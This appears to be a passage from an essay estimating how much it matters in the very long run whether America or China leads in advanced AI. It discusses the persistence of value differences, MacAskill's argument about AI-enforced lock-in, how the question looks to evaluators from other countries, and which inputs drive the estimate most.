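If every year is equally valuable, the estimate should use the last column. For the figure there to reach 50%, such events could happen only about once every 630,000 years, and no dynasty or constitution has lasted even a hundredth of that time. If civilisation keeps expanding into space, later years will be worth more, so the difference would have to last even longer.

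The 50% makes more sense as uncertainty about the rate. Perhaps a dominant country has an even chance of soon making its values practically permanent, and otherwise the effect of its leadership will vanish within a few thousand years. Tarsney makes the related point that when the rate is unknown, the longer a difference has survived, the more likely it is that the events that could erase it are rare.

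A lasting difference also requires both alternatives to last. Even if an American-led world stayed liberal for a million years, the choice would hardly matter if a Chinese-led world became just as liberal within two centuries. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* gives a reason to expect this, citing Christian Welzel's study of support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression, which used World Values Survey data from 87 countries. The divide between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. This suggests development could close much of the gap, although countries' values have on the whole moved further apart since 1981.

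MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the future may be much less changeable than the past. Rulers have always died, their successors have held different values, and inventions, disasters and foreign rivals have disrupted rulers' plans. Advanced technology could remove all these causes of change. People might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. A civilisation that had made nearly every possible discovery would face no more upheavals from new ones, and a country that ruled the world would have no rivals.

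MacAskill's most detailed example is a dominant country that wants to keep its constitution forever. The country trains an AI system to understand the constitution, gives the system the power to enforce it, and stores copies of the system in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions of the system learn and change, the country reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution as first intended.

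A government would not need all this technology at the start. If it was secure for 10 years, it could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill gives American or Chinese dominance as an example of an outcome that could permanently affect the future's expected value, even if the system of government later changed a great deal.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much remains undecided, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. He therefore expects most of the variance to remain at the end of the century. Although he isn't estimating whether a difference between America and China would persist, his view gives no reason to put the chance of persistence far above 50% and some reason to put it lower.

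Persistence and convergence also affect each other. A country that made its constitution permanent and designed citizens to approve of it would be unlikely to change its mind on reflection. If the difference could persist only this way, the chance of non-convergence, given persistence, might be 95% instead of 70%, which would raise the intermediate case from 10.5 points to about 14. But a country could instead permanently commit to open debate, which would leave room for its values to converge with those the other country would have reached.

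### Evaluators from neither country

For someone who is neither American nor Chinese, the estimate is the loss if China leads minus the loss if America leads, with the difference multiplied by the same 35%. A positive result means this person loses less if America leads, and a negative one means they lose less if China leads. These losses are also illustrative and are for the case of intermediate fragility.

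| The evaluator's values | Loss if America leads | Loss if China leads | Expected advantage of America, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much closer to American values | 35% | 60% | 8.75 |
| Equally far from both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Much closer to Chinese values | 60% | 35% | −8.75 |

In surveys, Canada is very close to the United States, and Vietnam is closer to China than any other country is, so many Canadians might be in the first row and many Vietnamese in the third. The person in the middle row would lose 60% whichever country led, so they have no reason to prefer either. They would gain much more from persuading both to share power or protect outsiders than from helping one win. If their values were robust or extremely fragile, the choice of country would again make little absolute difference.

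An outsider can also have more at stake than a citizen of either country. In the imaginary survey on animal welfare, the average answer is 6 in A and 5 in B, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose that losses grow with the square of the distance between the evaluator's view and the one that prevails, and that a distance of one standard deviation means a loss of 4%. An evaluator at A's average loses nothing if A's average view prevails and 1% if B's does. An outsider who answered 9 loses 9% under A and 16% under B, so the choice between A and B matters seven times as much to them.

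Outsiders, unlike most citizens, also worry about whether the leading country would care about foreigners at all. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that Western thought contains ideals of human equality and rights with no close equivalent in Confucianism, so an American-led system would be more likely to look after non-citizens, even though American policy often falls short of those ideals. Another reply suggests that such ideals could also be dangerous, because a country that considers its values right for everybody may be more likely to try to impose them on the whole world than one that considers its values right only for itself.

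To an outsider with satiable values, this could matter more than any difference in ideals. For example, a farmer in Kenya might be almost completely satisfied if her descendants had a small, secure share of the world's wealth. If America had an 80% chance of providing it and China a 70% chance, and she would lose everything otherwise, the expected difference would be 3.5 points in America's favour. Swapping the percentages would favour China by the same amount. The replies are impressions of the two cultures, not measurements, so they don't settle which percentage should be higher.

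### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The next table starts from the intermediate case and varies one input at a time across a range that seems reasonable.

| Input | Range | Expected difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of persistence | 1% to 90% | 0.2 to 19 |
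| Difference between the two losses | 1 to 30 points | 0.35 to 10.5 |
| Chance of non-convergence | 30% to 95% | 4.5 to 14 |

Persistence affects the estimate most, and its lower limit could easily be smaller, since average persistence was only 0.1% when effects faded about once every thousand years. If the future is as changeable as the past, then the choice between America and China hardly matters in the very long run, even if it matters a great deal to people alive this century.

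The difference between the losses has the next-largest effect on the estimate. Better surveys could narrow its range somewhat, but they couldn't show how either country would use power that nobody has ever had. The dispute over convergence has the smallest effect. Moving from a 30% to a 95% chance that the two populations would still disagree after reflection only about triples the estimate.
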